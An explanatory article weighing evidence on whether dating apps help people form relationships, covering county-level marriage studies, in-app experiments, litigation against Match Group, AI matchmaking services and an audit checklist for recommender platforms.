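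Michigan Public quotes a Pew survey in which one in ten partnered Americans had met their partner through a dating site or app. Counting couples this way shows that the services have worked for millions of people, but not what share of users they have worked for. Measuring that share requires following everyone who joined.

### Marriage and divorce by county

Ershov and colleagues avoided the bias towards couples by studying whole populations. They measured how often people in each US county used dating services and compared this with the numbers of marriages and divorces registered there the following year. They used browsing records from 2002 to 2013 for desktop sites. The data on mobile apps came from people paid to share their phone activity and covered 2017 to 2023, excluding the pandemic years 2020 and 2021.

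| Effect of 1% more use | Desktop sites | Mobile apps |
|---|---|---|
| Marriages | No detectable effect | 0.40% fewer |
| Divorces | 0.50% more | 0.33% fewer |
| Strength of the instrument (10 or more is the usual standard) | 2.5 for marriages, 3.1 for divorces | 2.6 for marriages, 2.2 for divorces |
| Result of a comparison without the instrument | No significant effect | No significant effect |

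In an average county, the divorce figures amount to about 0.8 more divorces a year in the desktop period and 0.3 fewer in the mobile period.

Comparing counties directly could mislead, because a county with many single people may have both heavy app use and an unusual number of weddings. The researchers therefore used an instrument, something that changes app use in a county but has no other connection with marriages there. Their main instrument was app use in counties 20 to 100 kilometres away. Popular apps let users see people up to 160 kilometres away, so when more people join in one county, the app becomes more useful to people in nearby counties.

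The calculation is a ratio, like Levitt's for the coin tosses. Suppose that when app use nearby is 10% higher, local use is 2% higher and local marriages are 0.8% lower. If nearby users affect local marriages only through local app use, then 1% more local use lowers local marriages by 0.8/2 = 0.4%.

This goes wrong if neighbouring counties share some other change, such as rising rents or declining churchgoing. If such a trend accounts for half of the 0.8% fall in marriages, the true effect is 0.2% for each 1% rise in app use. A weak instrument magnifies the error. If local use rises by 0.5% instead of 2%, a trend that lowers marriages by 0.4% produces an apparent effect of 0.8% for each 1% rise in use, even if apps have no effect.

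Ershov and colleagues acknowledge that their instrument may be weak and report several checks. The effects disappeared when they replaced the nearby counties with random ones, but this check can't detect a trend that neighbouring counties share. When they used counties farther away, up to 200 kilometres, the effects kept the same direction and the instrument became stronger. If the instrument works because neighbours use the same app to meet each other, though, it should become weaker with distance.

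There are other reasons for doubt:

- If the estimate for mobile apps held for larger changes, a 50% rise in app use would cut marriages by about 15%, which seems too much.
- The researchers suggest that divorces fell partly because there were fewer marriages. But they measured both in the same year, and few couples divorce within months of their wedding. A regional trend that affects both would explain the pattern more easily.
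- In the desktop period, the estimated effect on marriages is almost exactly zero, but a test designed for weak instruments rejects an effect of zero (p = 0.003). One explanation is that some of the other instruments, such as income and population in nearby counties, affect local marriages directly.
- With a one-year lag, app use in 2019 appears to be paired with marriages in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted weddings more in some places than in others.

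The direct comparisons don't show that apps have no effect either. The researchers estimated app use from small samples, in some counties only a handful of households, and the random errors in such estimates can hide real effects.

The results for particular groups are even less certain. Apps marketed for serious relationships lowered marriages by about as much as casual ones did (0.18% against 0.16% for each 1% of extra use). Apps for LGBTQ+ users raised marriages very slightly. Ershov and colleagues think this is because these users had few ways to meet one another before.

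Ershov and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether people are better or worse off. Even a perfect instrument would not justify one, because they can count marriages but can't measure how good they are. More divorces could mean that dating sites produced worse couples or that they helped people leave unhappy marriages. In the desktop period, the increase in divorces came mainly from users over 35, who were more likely to be married already, which fits the second explanation. Fewer marriages could mean that people failed to find partners, avoided bad ones or married later. In the researchers' model, easier search makes any two people less likely to match but raises the value of searching.

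### Experiments inside the apps

Experiments on the apps give firmer causal evidence, but they don't measure what happens after a match. *Search, Selectivity, and Market Thickness in Two-Sided Markets* (Yu, 2018), which appears to be an early version of work that Fong published in 2024, reports one such experiment. A dating app in two neighbouring countries gave randomly chosen users different information about how many potential partners or rivals they had.

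| What users believed | Likes for less desirable people | Likes for more desirable people | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% more potential partners | 3% less likely | 2.8% more likely | Fewer |
| 50% more rivals | 2.3% more likely | 4.5% less likely | More |

People who thought they had more choice became choosier and so got fewer matches, as search theory predicts. Yu then used a model to simulate real growth in the market. With 25% more men and women in a small market, men would get 12% fewer matches and women 18% fewer. Matches per user can therefore fall as an app grows, even if nobody has changed the ranking to slow people down.

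The other experiment tested a feature that users normally have to pay for. *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets* (Yoo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2016 trial with 100,000 new users of a dating service. For 30 days, half could see whether the person on the screen had already liked them. The others could find out only by liking that person first and risking rejection.

Users who could see who liked them matched with people who differed more from them in age, education, body type and race but were closer to them in desirability. They approached people they would otherwise have thought unlikely to be interested. Yoo and colleagues used this behaviour to estimate people's preferences, then simulated whole markets with the Gale–Shapley algorithm. When women proposed in the simulation, the free information raised partners' positions in men's rankings by 1.1 percentage points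 and in women's rankings by 2.3. Removing every friction would have raised them by 2.9 and 9.7 points.

Those gains are small, come from one feature, and rely on a model. The trial tracked people on the app for three months, so it can't show whether better-ranked partners led to better relationships. It does show that the company was charging for information that would have helped its free users. The free version made people's searches harder than necessary, which goes beyond the common practice of charging for a better product. An auditor should ask for the results of such trials because they measure what users lose without a subscription.

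### Do the apps prolong the search on purpose?

Critics often say that dating apps aim for engagement. Leiken (2026), in *Match Group Doesn't Want You to Find Love*, argues that they do so because a user who finds a partner leaves, and compares the endless queue of profiles to a slot machine. Leiken has worked on safety policy at a large technology platform, but the article relies on personal experience and reasoning about incentives, and it cites no internal documents from a dating company.

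On Valentine's Day 2024, six users made the same charge in a California lawsuit against Match Group, seeking to represent many others. They alleged, in a complaint quoted by Fortune (2024), that Match encouraged addiction to its apps to sell expensive subscriptions and keep people using them. Match called the claims "preposterous" and, as Top Class Actions reports, said that countless users had started relationships and deleted the apps.

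The court never ruled on the users' claims. Match argued that the users had agreed at sign-up to settle disputes through private arbitration. In 2024 the judge accepted this and ruled that they had to bring their claims individually (Clarkson Law Firm's *Dating app class-action must go to arbitration* (2024)). The case had ended by December 2025 (MLex's *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (2025)). Arbitration is usually confidential, so any evidence it produces may never become public. By contrast, Leiken notes that in 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case over similar design features.

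Match's reply doesn't resolve the dispute, because a platform that delays matches could also point to countless relationships. In Gieselmann's example, such a platform produces the same couples as one that doesn't delay matches, only later. The critics' evidence is also weak. The fall in marriages that Ershov and colleagues estimate, if real, could come from users who became choosier, as those in Yu's experiment did.

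"Prolonging the search" can mean several things, and each would leave different traces inside a company:

- If an app makes people use it more than they want to, surveys should find a lot of unwanted time, and that time should fall when the company removes features such as late-night notifications.
- If an app holds back good candidates, the people it predicts are a user's best matches should appear later than they could have, or mainly after she pays.
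- If a company neglects better predictions, its records should contain changes that helped users find partners but that it rejected because they lowered revenue.

The last kind of record would be the most informative. Suppose a company tests a new ranking. Under the old one, 10% of users are in a relationship a year later and each user brings in $60. Under the new one, the figures are 12% and $54. For every 100 users, the company loses $600 and 2 more people are in a relationship, so if it rejects the new ranking, it values each additional person in a relationship at less than $300. A single rejection may have an innocent explanation, but a pattern of rejections across fifty such decisions would be hard to explain away. If the company usually accepted the loss, the charge would be mostly wrong.

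Quite possibly, no company has these figures, because none has followed its users for a year. If so, nobody could show that a company had knowingly traded relationships for revenue, but the company also couldn't support a claim that successful outcomes drive its business.

### The industry in late 2026

Dating apps are under pressure to change. Marketplace reports that their global revenue fell for the first time in 2025, and an investment firm is taking Bumble private. Match's revenue fell 1.2% from a year earlier to $853 million in the second quarter of 2026, but its operating margin rose from 22.5% to 28.8% (StockStory's *MTCH Q2 Deep Dive* (2026)). The number of paying users on Match's apps fell again in the third quarter.

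These figures don't show whether the apps are getting worse at matching, because people who leave with a partner and people who give up both reduce the count. Surveys and press reports suggest that many users are tired of swiping, so disappointment probably explains much of the decline.

Companies are responding by trying to get people to meet sooner. Tinder and Bumble now organise events, and Hinge lets friends and family comment on a user's profile, according to Semafor's *Dating apps add friction back into romance* (2026). These comments may be useful, since friends know things about a person that a profile leaves out. Michigan Public suggests going further, with something like the history reports for used cars, though it expects daters to object to ratings by their exes.

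Other services replace the queue of profiles with an AI matchmaker. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes a woman who talked to the app Known for about 15 minutes about her upbringing, past relationships and what she wanted. Weeks later, the app proposed one man, with a written explanation of why they might suit each other. He wasn't her type, and she didn't want to pay the $15 fee to meet him.

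A service that charges for each meeting has a reason to propose people who will both say yes, and it earns nothing from months of browsing. But at $15 a meeting, someone who needs ten dates to find a partner pays $150, so the service still earns more when dates fail. Grindr's AI service, Edge, charges $120 a month to recommend dates, so like any subscription, it earns more the longer a user searches.

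Offering only a few introductions also makes each prediction matter more. Someone who gets one suggestion in several weeks can't make up for a poor ranking by swiping through 500 profiles. Joel and colleagues could not predict from questionnaires which people would like each other at a speed-dating event. A 15-minute conversation may reveal more than a questionnaire, but Known would have to show this by comparing its choices with random introductions between people who meet each other's basic requirements.

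None of these companies appears to regularly publish the share of new members who are in a relationship a year or more later. They could find out at modest cost by following a random sample of the people who join in a given month. An outside researcher should hold the sample's contact details and publish the results whatever they are.

### A checklist for other platforms

An auditor can ask the same questions about a recommender of homes, degrees or pensions. Each cell below gives the evidence to request or the problem to look for.

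| Question | Property portal | University recommender | Pension service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the ranking maximise? | Messages to agents, or moves that buyers still endorse later | Applications or enrolments, or degrees that students finish and value | Sign-ups, or retirement income after fees |
| Who earns more if the user chooses slowly or badly? | Agents and advertisers who pay per enquiry | Universities that pay per enrolment | Fund managers who pay commission |
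| Does payment change what the user sees? | Sponsored homes above better ones | Partner universities above cheaper or more suitable ones | The firm's own funds above identical cheaper ones |
| Do the forecasts come true? | Predicted prices against sale prices | Predicted chances against actual admissions and graduations | Predicted charges against charges paid |
| Does it send too many people to the same options? | Several buyers directed to one house | The same five courses for everyone with similar grades | Seldom a problem, since most funds can take more savers |
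| What happened to everyone who started in a given month? | Who bought, who gave up, and who would buy the same home again | Who got a place, finished, dropped out or regretted the subject | Who joined, what they paid, and who understood what they had chosen |
| What did the operator do when revenue and results conflicted? | Tests in which people found homes sooner but made fewer enquiries | Tests in which fewer students chose partner universities but more graduated | Tests in which savers paid lower fees but commission fell |
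| Who outside the company can check? | Researchers who sample buyers from public sale records | Education ministries with records of graduation and earnings | Regulators with records of fees and balances |

The auditor should record how strong the evidence is for each answer. A company's description of its own algorithm is the weakest evidence. A training target written in the code, a financial filing or a regulator's finding is better, and an outcome measured by an independent researcher is better still. For example, the claim that Hinge uses stable matching comes from Hinge itself, while the evidence that Grindr depends on subscribers comes from its financial reports.

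If time is short, the most useful questions are what happened to everyone who started in a given month and what the operator did when revenue conflicted with results for users. An operator can describe its objective almost however it likes, but it can't easily invent years of records of what it launched and turned down. Refusing to share those records doesn't prove that it harms its users, but an auditor should then give it no credit for good intentions.

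A regulator or university can do some of this work without the services' cooperation. It can recruit people as they begin looking for a home or a degree, record which services they use, and follow them until well after they have decided. Because people choose their own services, the researchers would have to account for differences between each service's users. They could reduce that problem by paying a randomly chosen half of the participants to use a particular service, then comparing the two halves.
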